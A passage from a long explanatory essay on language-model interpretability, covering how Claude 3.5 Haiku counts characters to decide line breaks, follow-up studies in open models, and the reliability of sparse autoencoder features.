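The number of possible games cannot be the whole explanation, though, because whether a short description exists also depends on the game's structure. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of objects from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. With enough large heaps, Nim has more possible games than any figure given for Go. Yet a player can play perfectly by following one rule, which is to leave an even number of 1s in every column when the heap sizes are written in binary. Heaps of 3, 5 and 6, or 011, 101 and 110, have two 1s in each column, so the player who has to move from there will lose against a perfect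 opponent.

Lillicrap and Kording give more direct evidence from trained networks. Researchers had tried to compress networks that classify photographs but could not readily get below about 100,000 parameters. They also could not readily turn even the much simpler networks that recognise handwritten digits into a human-readable form.

Lindsay replies that a trained network should at least have some description shorter than a list of all its weights and activations. This is probably true, but it is a weak claim, because a description half as long as a list of a billion weights would satisfy it and still be too long for anyone to read.

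A better reply is that a system can be hard to compress as a whole while each of its parts is easy to describe. If *K* is the length of the shortest description of something, then for a system of *n* parts, up to a small constant,

*K*(system) ≤ *K*(part 1) + … + *K*(part *n*) + *K*(how the parts connect).

A large value on the left therefore puts a lower limit on the total length of the parts and connections, but not on the length of any one part. Lillicrap and Kording cite an estimate that people store about 1.5 megabytes of information when they learn a language. If that information consisted of 10,000 equal, independent pieces, each would take 150 characters, about one or two sentences. A person could look up any one of them, though not keep all 10,000 in mind.

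This reply could fail because of the last term. If each part's effect depends on the activity of many others, as in the prefrontal cells with nonlinear mixed selectivity, most of the description may be about the connections. Whether a language model is like this has to be tested empirically and cannot be settled by the compressibility argument.

Work on image networks gives one positive answer. Olah points to Cammarata and colleagues, who in 2021 wrote a replacement for a large piece of an image network from scratch and spliced it into the model. Lillicrap and Kording's pessimism about image recognition could still be justified, since they were writing about the whole network and Cammarata and colleagues explained only a piece of one.

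The heavy tail remains a serious obstacle to explaining the whole model. With the same α of 0.1, explaining the thousand most useful skills would account for only about half of the avoidable loss, and explaining the million most useful would still leave about a quarter unexplained. Explaining one skill also does not show whether the model reaches the same answer in a different way when the prompt changes.

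### The argument in 2025 and 2026

Recent critics base their case more on the size of the models than on the absence of a known variable. In 2025 Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that it may be impossible to explain a terabyte-sized model briefly enough for a person to grasp. They prefer to work down from a model's behaviour and large-scale patterns in its activations. Their argument about size is essentially Lillicrap and Kording's, and the same reply applies, because it counts against a complete explanation more than against explanations of parts.

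In *The Giant Hippocampus*, Seol (2026) argues from the microprocessor study that if complete knowledge of a chip with about 3,510 transistors does not explain it, there is no chance of explaining a language model with 175 billion parameters that way. In his view, interpretability researchers repeat Jonas and Kording's mistake because they lack a prior theory of which structures do what. He proposes building AI systems from specialised modules whose functions designers fix before training.

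The first step is too quick, because complete knowledge of the 6502 did lead to understanding for people who knew about registers and binary arithmetic. Jonas and Kording deliberately applied their methods without that knowledge, and those methods failed. Seol also describes activation patching as a way of mapping correlations, but it tests causes, by replacing some of a model's activations with others and measuring the change in its output. Its weaknesses are those of a lesion study, which differ from those of a correlational method. His proposal to specify functions in advance is closer to the pessimistic account, since it would supply by design some of what experimenters already knew about the owl.

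Defenders of interpretability mostly point to access and results. In a 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, writes that neural networks were conventionally seen as inscrutable for decades, and presents Olah's work as one of the first systematic attempts to prove otherwise. In the 2026 talk, Olah told neuroscientists that language models are easier to study than brains, and that people who cannot understand the models probably will not understand brains. This is a good reason to study language models, but they may still be too hard to understand.

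*From Prediction to Understanding* (2025) takes a neuroscience perspective and makes the stronger claim that many behaviours of language models reduce to simple linear operations on their activations. For example, researchers can steer some behaviours with targeted changes to the activations. If the claim is right, researchers may be able to find some of the missing variables, although being able to steer a behaviour does not necessarily mean being able to explain it.

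Some interpretability researchers no longer aim for a complete account. In late 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind said it was moving away from trying to fully reverse-engineer models and towards more specific problems on which it could measure progress.

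## A narrow task inside a language model: deciding when to break a line

Emails, source code, court rulings and scanned articles often keep every line within a set number of characters, so a network that predicts such text well has to predict where the lines end. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) explains how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, does this. The problem is far narrower than explaining a whole model, and the quantities it involves are easy to write down. It therefore comes close to what Konishi's group had with the owl, a variable they could control and a single function to explain.

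### The task and its variables

Gurnee and colleagues took ordinary prose, removed its line breaks and put new ones in at the last word boundary that kept each line within a set width. They used 28 widths, from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. By the third line of a passage, the model predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability at every width.

A person can see when a line is nearly full, but the model receives only a sequence of tokens, each an arbitrary number in a vocabulary, with no letters and no margin. Gurnee and colleagues diagram an example in the 2026 archival version of their paper. Two lines wrapped at 50 characters are followed by the unfinished line "element with atomic number 13, also called", which has 42 characters and leaves room for 8 more. The next word should be "aluminum", which takes 9 characters with its space, so the line has to break. If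 the atomic number were 50, the next word would be "tin", which takes 4 characters with its space and fits.

With *i* for the characters so far and *j* for the length of the next word, the line should break when

*j* > *k* − *i*.

| Quantity | Value in the example | Where Gurnee and colleagues found it |
|---|---|---|
| Characters so far (*i*) | 42 | first layers, on every token |
| Line width (*k*) | 50 | on the tokens that end a line |
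| Characters remaining (*k* − *i*) | 8 | about a third of the way through the model |
| Length of the next word (*j*) | 9 for "aluminum", 4 for "tin" | combined with the characters remaining near the end of the model |

The model has to infer the line width, which is 50, from the earlier lines. The first line of the example has 49 characters, and the next word, "the", would have made it 53, so the width could be anything from 49 to 52. The second line does not narrow this range. "Aluminum" followed by a full stop would bring the third line to 52 characters, so it would fit only if the width were 52. A careful reader would therefore expect a line break but not be certain of it, and the model gave the newline a probability of 0.79. Gurnee and colleagues did not determine how close the model comes to the best possible inference from these limits.

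### Counting the characters

Most of the counting happens in the first two layers, in components called attention heads. For each token, an attention head assigns weights to that token and the earlier ones, then adds a weighted sum of information from them to the current token's activations. Every layer has many heads, and each assigns weights in its own way.

A token's activations already reflect its length when they enter the first layer. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these activations for each token length from 1 to 14 characters, and the averages formed a roughly circular pattern. Claude 3.5 Haiku counts the characters in a line by combining rough estimates from several heads, although one head could in principle do this by adding up the lengths of all the tokens since the last newline.

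At the start of a line, such a head puts all its weight on the newline before it. After *s* tokens it begins to spread its weight over recent tokens, up to a maximum of *r*. A token has about four characters on average, so the head's contribution amounts to

- about 4*s* characters while its weight is on the newline;
- about 4(*s* + *r*) characters once none of its weight is there, because the line must by then contain at least *s* + *r* tokens.

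The head then adjusts its estimate up or down if the tokens it covers are longer or shorter than average. For one head that the paper describes in detail, *s* is about 4. If *r* is 8, that head's estimate is about 16 characters early in a line and about 48 after the twelfth token. This head alone counts poorly, but other heads switch at different points. Five heads in the first layer together account for 93 per cent of the variance in the true count, and 11 heads in the first two layers account for 97 per cent. The heads in the second layer improve the estimate by using both the token lengths and the first layer's result.

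This account leaves out the small feed-forward networks that follow the attention heads in each layer. Gurnee and colleagues set them aside because the heads affected the representation of the count four times as much.

### Why the count lies on a curve

A weighted sum of the activations after the second layer predicts the count with an *R*² of 0.985. Dictionary learning, which rewrites activations as sums of a few learned features, produced ten features that each respond to a range of counts. One was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. For most counts two of them are active at once, and the ranges widen as the count grows. The activations therefore do not simply move further along one direction as the line fills up. The paper notes that the features' tuning curves look like those of place cells in a rat running along a track.

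Gurnee and colleagues then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. Six principal components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance among these averages, which traced a twisting curve, rather like a helix, within those six dimensions. In Perich's terms, the curve has an intrinsic dimension of one and an embedding dimension of about six. The ten features can reconstruct the curve almost exactly, apart from slight kinks.

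Storing the count along a curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart to survive noise without letting any of the values grow very large. If 150 counts were equally spaced along a straight line, the largest value would have to be 150 times the smallest. Giving each count its own direction would also avoid large values, but it would use up 150 dimensions.

Because the counts are squeezed into six dimensions, the similarity between their activations rises and falls with distance. Counts close to one another have similar activations, counts further apart have opposed activations, and counts further apart still have slightly similar activations again. Gurnee and colleagues call this ringing, after the oscillation that follows a sharp peak in a filtered signal. They reproduced it by simulating 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, each attracted to its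 near neighbours and repelled by all the others.

### Comparing the count with the width

The curve also lets the model compare the count with the line width. An attention head computes a list of numbers called the query for the current token, and another called the key for each earlier token. The larger the product of query and key, the more weight the earlier token receives. Here the current token carries the count, and the newline at the end of the previous line carries the width.

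If the count and the width were plain numbers on a line, multiplying them would be useless. A count of 42 and a width of 50 would give 2,100, while a count of 100 and a width of 150 would give 15,000, although the second line has far more room left. On a circle, multiplication does measure the difference. Place the count *i* at the angle ω*i* and the width *k* at the angle ω*k*. The product of the two positions is then

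cos ω(*k* − *i*),

which is largest when the line is exactly full. If the head first turns the counts forward by an angle ωε, the product becomes

cos ω(*k* − *i* − ε),

which is largest when exactly ε characters remain, whatever the width.

One circle gives only a coarse measurement. Suppose a full turn corresponds to 150 characters and ε is 5. The product is 1 when 5 characters remain and only falls to 0.88 when 17 remain. Adding a second circle that turns six times as fast changes the totals to 2 and −0.12, which are easy to tell apart. But with 30 characters remaining, the total rises again to 1.5 because the faster circle has completed a full turn. This is a crude version of the ringing. It does little harm in the model because an attention head converts its products into weights exponentially, so the highest product dominates.

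The real curve is more complicated than two circles, but the head transforms it in much the same way. In the model's ordinary activations, the direction for a given count and the direction for the same width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25, where 1 would mean they coincide. After one head's transformation, the similarity rises to almost 1, and each count best matches a slightly larger width. A randomly chosen head in the same layer showed almost no such pattern. Gurnee and colleagues call heads that do this boundary heads.

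The model has several boundary heads, usually in sets of about three with different offsets. A single head's response rises and then falls, so it takes the same value at two distances. For example, one head gave similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Its output changed most with up to 10 characters remaining, or between 15 and 20. A second head's output changed most between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15, so the sum of the three outputs distinguished the whole range. After finding one head, Gurnee and colleagues predicted that there must be others, and then found them.

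This closely resembles Jeffress's idea for the ears, but uses a fixed offset between two counts instead of a fixed delay between two arrival times. Jeffress proposed his circuit as a theory, while Gurnee and colleagues worked out theirs after finding its parts.

### Whether the next word fits

Late in the model, about nine-tenths of the way through, the characters remaining and the length of the next word occupy nearly perpendicular sets of directions. Treat them as the two axes of a graph. The cases where the word is too long then lie on one side of a diagonal line and the cases where it fits lie on the other, so a weighted sum is enough to separate them. (The paper prints the condition for a break the wrong way round, as the characters remaining being at least equal to the word's length.)

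Some features respond only when the next word is too long for the space left on the line. In the aluminum example, one of these influenced the answer more than any other feature, and its two main inputs were a feature for the word "aluminum" and one that signals the approaching end of the line. Other features respond when the word just fits, and make a newline less likely.

Gurnee and colleagues tested the dividing line on real text. Given one place where the text should break and one where it should not, both chosen at random, the dividing line ranked them correctly 91 per cent of the time. Some of the errors arise because the simplified rule uses only three dimensions, and others because Claude 3.5 Haiku does not always predict the next word correctly.

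### Removing the count, changing it and confusing it

To check that the model uses the count, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the count's main components from the activations in one early layer. The model's predictions became much worse when the next token was a newline and hardly changed otherwise. As a baseline, they also deleted the same number of random directions. This is a lesion study like the one on the microprocessor, but the damaged part had a known role, and they measured the effect on every kind of token.

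They also replaced the count with a false one. For the activations *a* at the end of the aluminum line they substituted

*a* − μ<sub>42</sub> + μ<sub>*c*</sub>,

where μ<sub>*c*</sub> is the average activation for tokens at count *c*. The word and the rest of the text stayed the same, and only the apparent length of the line changed. Doing this in three neighbouring early layers altered the model's decision about the break, even when they changed only the six dimensions that hold the curve. A similar substitution in the two dimensions that hold the characters remaining also worked. These experiments are more specific than a deletion, because they move the model's behaviour in a direction that the explanation predicts.

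For another test, Gurnee and colleagues looked for other functions of the counting heads. In files that record changes to a program's code, the characters @@ mark a place where a reader might want to restart a count. In these files, some heads that normally link each newline to the previous one linked it to the @@ instead. So they inserted @@ into the aluminum example, where it means nothing, without changing the length of the line. Part of the heads' weight moved to the @@, and the newline prediction failed.

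They then tried 180 different pairs of characters in the same position. Most pairs moderately lowered the probability of a newline, which usually remained the top prediction. A few, mostly programming symbols, disrupted the prediction badly. The pairs that drew the most attention away from the newline also tended to disrupt the prediction most. The @@ also misled the model when it was asked which of two lines was shorter. Gurnee and colleagues compare these failures with visual illusions such as the Müller-Lyer figure, in which arrowheads make a line look longer or shorter, though they claim no direct analogy. The test is persuasive because nobody would have thought to try @@ without knowing how the heads worked.

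### What the account leaves out

The largest gap in this explanation is how the model works out the line width. Claude 3.5 Haiku measures the length of each earlier line with attention heads that partly differ from those that measure the current line. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how it combines those lengths into one width. It might take the longest line so far, or an average that gives more weight to recent lines. These methods would give different answers in a document whose width changes halfway down, but Gurnee and colleagues did not study such documents.

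Gurnee and colleagues also did not study how the model allows for errors in its own count. Probes after the second layer estimated the count with a typical error of five characters, but in the aluminum example an error of one character could change the decision. The curve becomes sharper in later layers, which must help. They did not cover words that span several tokens, cases where several next words of different lengths are plausible, or special text such as links and footnotes. They could describe how the model settles on "aluminum" only as a network of features, without a geometric account like the one for counting.

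Gurnee and colleagues compared a model's predictions at the end of a line with its predictions for the same text without line breaks. The two differed too much for the model's last step to be taking the probability of every word that is too long to fit and moving it to the newline.

### How they found the variables

Gurnee and colleagues first tried to find the mechanism by training probes and swapping activations. They made little progress, even though the variables to look for seem obvious from a description of the task. They had been looking for a blend of the position in the line and the line width, but the model represents the two separately. They had not expected to find the width only on the newline tokens. They also assumed, in their first probes, that each quantity lay along a straight line.

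The features from dictionary learning corrected them, but these were also hard to interpret at first. Dozens seemed vaguely connected with newlines, and reading the passages that activated them did not show how they differed. Their roles became clear only when Gurnee and colleagues ran them on the rewrapped prose and plotted their activity against the character counts. One family, for example, tracks how many characters were left over when the line ended, though it looks at first like a set of plain newline features. The leftover count helps to predict the next word, which must have been too long to fit in that space.

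Gurnee and colleagues therefore followed the same sequence of survey, guess and sweep as the discoverers of orientation tuning and grid cells, and they succeeded even though some of what they believed beforehand was wrong. The sweep was possible only because character counts are easy to compute and vary. If the features had tracked something like a sentence's irony, nobody could have varied it in 28 even steps.

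Gurnee and colleagues write that studying the geometry is straightforward for known continuous variables but difficult for concepts with no obvious scale, and that it takes a great deal of researchers' time. The alternative is to stop at the list of features and their interactions. They think such a list may be a true description, but it splits one curve into ten pieces and multiplies the connections between them, which they call a "complexity tax". In this case, someone had to draw the curve by hand to avoid that added complexity.

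Gurnee and colleagues also suggest that the mechanism was so clear because the task is natural for the model, meaning that it occurs often in pretraining text and the model does it consistently well. Even tiny models can do it. Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues found the cluster of fixed-width line breaks in one of the smallest models in its family. Gurnee and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that are natural in this sense over tasks that seem natural to people.

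Froemke's objection to calling behaviour natural merely because it is common applies less to language models. The pretraining loss is an average over tokens, so a skill lowers it largely in proportion to how often the skill helps. Frequency in the training text is therefore a reasonable guide to what pretraining shaped.

But choosing natural tasks has the same drawback as choosing specialised animals. If researchers study only what a model does often and well, their successes will show little about the rest of it. People also want explanations of behaviour that is unreliable or rare in the training text, and the line-break study does not estimate how hard such behaviour would be to explain.

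### Line breaks in open models

Claude 3.5 Haiku's weights are not public, so other groups have looked for the same mechanism in open-weight models. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) covers five model families. The researchers wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and checked how often each model's top prediction contained a newline where a line should end. They also fitted a probe for the character count at every layer and kept the best one.

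| Model | Line breaks predicted correctly | Layer with the best probe | Best probe's *R*² | Variance in three components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 78% | 11 | 0.87 | 94% |
| Qwen3-8B | 63% | 5 | 0.85 | 95% |
| Pythia-410m | 64% | 6 | 0.72 | 97% |
| Pythia-160m | 36% | 3 | 0.74 | 95% |
| GPT-2 | 12–20% across four sizes | 6 | 0.36 | 79% |

In the better models, the averages again formed a smooth, ordered curve, and individual features responded to limited ranges of counts. The best layer was never among the first two, whereas Gurnee and colleagues could read the count almost perfectly from those layers in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Three components held nearly all the variance, compared with six in Haiku, perhaps partly because T-Tech used a single line width and Gurnee and colleagues used 28. The helix in the strongest models made one turn in about 155 characters, close to the length of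 the lines. If the curve partly reflected the chosen texts, the turn might shrink for shorter lines, but T-Tech could not test this with one width.

The largest version of GPT-2 did far worse at breaking lines than Pythia-410m, a much smaller model, so size cannot explain the failure. The researchers suspect that the two models saw different amounts of formatted text in training. GPT-2's curve was also much less orderly. From one count to the next, its activity moved round the helix in the prevailing direction only 58 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent for Llama-3.1-8B. This fits the suggestion that models tend to have clear mechanisms for tasks they do well.

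A readable count only loosely predicts correct line breaks, however. Pythia-160m got barely a third of the breaks right, but its count was as easy to read as Pythia-410m's. The Gemma-3 models predicted 64 to 75 per cent of the breaks correctly, yet the best probe for Gemma-3-4B had an *R*² of only 0.49. A model can evidently represent the count without using it well, and it may use a count that a simple probe recovers poorly. T-Tech's results are correlations, so they do not show which of these models rely on the curve.

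Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, tested the importance of this geometry more directly by trying to repair it. They used Llama-3.1-8B, whose predicted breaks, for widths of up to 300 characters, missed the target by 13.5 characters on average. They trained a small set of added weights to move the average activation for each count towards its place on an ideal helix. This training never rewarded the model for breaking a line correctly, but the average error fell to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the correct breaks reduced it to 4.6. When the model had seen at least five earlier lines, the average errors of the two methods were within about 0.4 characters of each other.

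So the curve that Gurnee and colleagues described is related to how well another model performs the task. But when Todd and colleagues copied only the sharpened curve into the original model, this did not reproduce the improvement. Training towards the helix must also have changed something that the geometric account does not describe. In a parallel experiment on questions such as which month comes four months after June, they recovered most of the improvement by copying the 16 directions in which the trained and original models differed most.

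### Other quantities that come in order

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, studied four ordered quantities other than character counts in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the position of entries in a table, and the size of numbers to the nearest power of ten. They averaged the activations for each value, as Gurnee and colleagues had, and counted the components needed to explain 90 per cent of the variance.

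| Quantity | Components needed | Best probe on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| Table column | 1 | 98–100% correct |
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% correct |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 94–95% correct |
| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% correct |
| Size of a number | 4–5 | *R*² of 0.54–0.69 |

Their explanation is that a quantity gets a clean, one-dimensional curve when the model can compute it locally, from the token's identity. Indentation and table rows require information from several positions, and the size of a number requires reading its meaning, so these produce messier arrangements. They found no orderly curve for the size of a number. None of the 20 features that varied most with it rose or fell steadily as the numbers grew.

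The evidence for this pattern has weak points. Bracket depth is one of the two clean cases, but its probe scored above 99 per cent on the training examples and only just over 50 per cent on new ones. In the model that Bassi and Tomar illustrate, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical, so the model's single component may mostly separate depth 0 from everything else. It is also doubtful that depth is a local quantity, since the same bracket can appear at any depth.

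The number of components measures embedding dimension, so by that measure the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku would look high-dimensional, even though a single number specifies the activity's position on its curve. The two or three components for indentation could likewise contain a single curve. The character count also depends on every token since the last newline, so its curve clearly represents a quantity that is not local. Bassi and Tomar note this contrast and call their classification tentative because it rests on four tasks.

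In their other experiment, they replaced the leading directions for one value with those for another. Probe accuracy for indentation in Gemma-2-2B fell from 93 per cent to 43 per cent, while replacing random directions made no difference. This shows that the information is concentrated in the leading directions, but not that the model uses it when writing. Gurnee and colleagues did test that for line breaks.

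Qwen3-4B rearranged its representations of indentation and number size much more strongly than either Gemma model did. The rearrangement kept indentation values in order, as the boundary heads do for characters, but scrambled the order of number sizes. Models that can report a quantity about equally well may therefore compute it in different ways, so an explanation of one model may not apply to the others.

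### From line breaks to countdowns

A part found through one task may have a wider function, as the supposed Donkey Kong transistors do. Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) examined this possibility in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. Two of the three had led the line-break study, so this is not an independent check, but it used a different model and task.

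Dunefsky and colleagues asked the model to write sentences with a given number of words that ended in a given word. The length was almost always exact for requests of up to ten words. By copying activations between requests for different lengths, they found that the model last used the requested length at layer 18, where three attention heads read it. One had its largest output early in the sentence, another began to respond around the middle, and the third peaked just before the end. Their combined output grew steadily as the sentence approached the requested length, so the researchers call them countdown heads.

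The same heads also worked without a stated length. The text contained two random strings of the same length, between 30 and 50 characters, followed by the start of a third. The model normally predicted that the third would end at the same length. Dunefsky and colleagues replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters, and the model then usually predicted an end close to the shorter length. Inside the countdown heads, target lengths lay on one curve and current positions on another, and the two curves lined up where position equalled target. Gurnee and colleagues had found the same arrangement for line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

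Dunefsky and colleagues then searched ordinary text for other places where the heads were active. They found that the heads also help format tables drawn with keyboard characters and predict the end of tweets embedded in news articles. The heads also help predict where a DNA sequence stops, so researchers who first found them in a text about DNA could easily have named them after it.

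## Finding a language model's variables without naming them first

In the line-break study, dictionary learning led the researchers to correct their first guesses, although the method was given no information about character counts. If it worked this well everywhere, researchers would not need the kind of advance knowledge that Konishi's group had about the owl, because a program would find candidate variables.

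The method has roots in vision research. In 1996 Olshausen and Field wrote a program that searched for a set of small image patches from which it could rebuild photographs, using only a few patches at a time. Many of the resulting patches were short edges at particular angles, like the lines that Hubel and Wiesel's cells respond to most strongly, although the program contained nothing about orientation.

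### Activations as sparse sums

Researchers who apply dictionary learning to language models usually start from the superposition hypothesis. It holds that a model represents more properties than it has units by giving each property its own direction in the space of activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write this as

**x** = *a*<sub>1</sub>**f**<sub>1</sub> + *a*<sub>2</sub>**f**<sub>2</sub> + … + *a*<sub>m</sub>**f**<sub>m</sub>,

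where **x** is the list of activations for one token and the **f**s are the model's own directions. There are many more directions than units, but for any one token nearly all the *a*s are zero.

Nobody can observe the **f**s, so researchers train a small second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to estimate them. Its first half, the encoder, converts **x** into a long list of values, *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>m</sub>, none of them negative. The second half, the decoder, rebuilds the activations as

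**x̂** = **b** + *z*<sub>1</sub>**d**<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>**d**<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>**d**<sub>m</sub>,

where **b** is a constant and the **d**s are the learned features. Together they make up the dictionary. In the standard version, training minimises the average of

‖**x** − **x̂**‖² + λ(*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub> + … + *z*<sub>m</sub>).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that pushes most of the *z*s to zero, and λ sets its weight. A later version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the *k* largest values.

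*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) uses an example with two variables to explain what can go wrong. A network represents an object's colour (red, green or blue) and shape (circle, square or triangle). Suppose it represents a blue square by adding a "blue" direction to a "square" direction, each of length 1 and at right angles to the other. A dictionary with six features, one for each colour and one for each shape, can exactly rebuild the network's representations of all nine possible objects, using two features at a time. A dictionary with nine features, one for each combination, can do the same using one feature at a time.

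Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, so their losses differ only in the penalty. The first needs two values of 1 to represent a blue square, for a penalty of 2λ. The second needs a single value of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. If the dictionary has room for nine features, training will therefore favour "blue square", even though the network represents colour and shape separately. A dictionary with room for only six would have recovered the right variables, but a researcher would have to know how many there were to choose that size.

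### Putting names to the features

A trained dictionary is a list of unlabelled directions, called features. To label a feature, researchers collect texts that activate it and look for what the texts have in common. Dictionaries can have more than 100,000 features, so a language model usually does the labelling. Leask and colleagues, for example, gave GPT-4o-mini passages that activated a feature to varying degrees and asked it to describe the feature.

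Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, checked feature descriptions by scoring how well each one separated 100 passages that activated the feature from 100 that did not. Across two dictionaries of about 32,000 features each, the descriptions scored 0.72 on average, while guessing would score about 0.5.

Labelling the features reintroduces human guesses, because whoever writes the labels has to choose from familiar concepts and sees only the texts that somebody collected. The labels can be badly wrong. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports a feature that distinguished Italian examples from others. Given one Italian and one non-Italian example, it ranked them correctly 98.9 per cent of the time, but its automatic description was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

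Vilas and colleagues argue that automatic methods still depend on assumptions, such as the level at which to look for meaningful parts. Dictionary learning assumes that each part is a single direction, so it split the curve of character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku into ten features.

### Different random starts

If the features belong to the model, training a dictionary from different random starting weights should produce the same features. Paulo and Belrose tested this on Pythia-160M, a small open model. They trained two dictionaries on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the starting weights.

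The features in a dictionary come in no particular order, so the researchers used an algorithm to pair each feature in one dictionary with a different feature in the other, making the average similarity of the pairs as high as possible. They did this separately for the encoder and decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. This is fairly lenient, because it lets the two directions differ by up to about 45 degrees.

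The dictionaries shared only 42 per cent of their features. The figure was 30 per cent for dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model. Longer training raised the overlap, but adding more features lowered it. Dictionaries trained with the standard penalty shared more of their features than TopK dictionaries did, and earlier studies that used the penalty with smaller dictionaries had found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared.

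One explanation is that the model has a very long list of features and each dictionary captures a random sample of them. Paulo and Belrose's results from nine dictionaries count against the simplest version of this explanation. If every feature had the same 42 per cent chance of turning up in any other dictionary, only about 1 per cent would be missing from all eight others, but they found that about 35 per cent were. Evidently some features recur in nearly every run and others hardly ever do.

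A feature can have a readable label and still have no close match in the other dictionary. One feature responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865, but the most similar feature in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way of dividing up the activations, but not a list of the features that the model "truly" uses.

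*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) confirms the disagreement between runs and partly explains it. It reports that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to rebuild the activations and predict the next token. The unstable features contribute little individually and respond mostly to specific, rare words or characters, but as a group they cover much the same part of the space in every run. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same floor using different pairs of perpendicular axes and get different coordinates.

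If so, a dictionary trained from a different random start should also find the character count. It might divide the curve at different counts, but the curve would presumably be the same. The finding is less reassuring for rare behaviour. A feature that matters greatly in one text out of a million barely improves prediction on average, so these measures could not distinguish it from noise.

More training data also helps, up to a point. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared dictionaries trained on smaller samples of activations with a reference trained on 500 million tokens. For one type of dictionary on Gemma-2-2B, 2 per cent of the features closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction was close to the reference even at the smaller sizes, so a researcher who looked only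 at reconstruction error would have stopped adding data long before the features stabilised.

They also prove that, with enough data, separate runs will find the same features if four conditions hold. The most demanding condition is that all the best possible dictionaries contain the same features, apart from their order. That condition fails where the activations, like the floor, have no preferred axes, and no amount of data will then make two runs produce the same ones.

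### "Einstein" and its parts

Researchers had hoped that large enough dictionaries would produce what Leask and colleagues call canonical units, a unique and complete set of features that can't be broken down further. Paulo and Belrose's experiment tests uniqueness. Leask and colleagues tested the other two properties on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, using dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 features.

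To test whether a dictionary was complete, they added features to it from a larger one. If the reconstruction improved, the feature carried information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already held much the same information, so the reconstruction now included it twice. They found features of both kinds. For example, 657 features in a 1,536-feature dictionary had no close counterpart in a 768-feature one, including a feature that responded to the phrase "make sure".

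To see whether features have parts, they trained a second dictionary on the first dictionary's 49,152 feature directions. The second dictionary had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into features for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. They then gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's parts and asked it to pick the feature from five candidates. It was right for 73 per cent of 1,000 features, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing.

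This looks like the "blue square" problem in a real model. But the second dictionary accounted for only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions. It is also a sparse autoencoder, with the same bias towards short descriptions, so its parts may be no more basic than the features they replaced. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task.

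### Data with a known answer

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features to check a dictionary against. Korznikov and colleagues therefore generated synthetic activations from features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and combined about 20 of them to make each activation. They then trained four types of dictionary, giving each the correct number of features and the correct number active at a time.

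| | All features equally common | Some features much more common than others |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | about 67% for the three weaker types | 71% |
| True features recovered by TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| True features recovered by the other three | almost none | 7–9% |

In the first condition, one of the weaker dictionaries recovered only 3 of the 3,200 features with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, even though its reconstruction would normally be considered reasonably good. A dictionary of wrong directions can still have many combinations that come close to any given example, because there are more than 10⁵¹ ways to choose 20 features from 3,200.

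The second condition is more realistic, because some properties of text occur far more often than others. In that condition, all four types recovered almost only the most common features. This is the same heavy-tail problem that rare skills pose for anyone who hopes to explain a whole model.

Korznikov and colleagues then used real models, mainly Gemma-2-2B, to compare ordinary dictionaries with three restricted versions. The first kept its random feature directions fixed throughout training, the second let each direction turn only slightly from its random start, and the third kept its random encoder fixed. For how well descriptions fitted the features, the restricted versions scored 0.87 and ordinary dictionaries scored 0.90. On a test of editing specific facts, the restricted versions scored 0.73 and ordinary dictionaries scored 0.72.

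Good scores on these tests are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's variables, though the results don't show that ordinary dictionaries learn nothing. In the version whose directions could move only slightly, each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction, which allows a turn of 37 degrees. A direction that began at right angles to a true feature could end up 53 degrees from it, with a similarity of 0.6, so this version could still learn. The scores of the version with fully random directions are harder to explain this way.

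### Competition from simple probes

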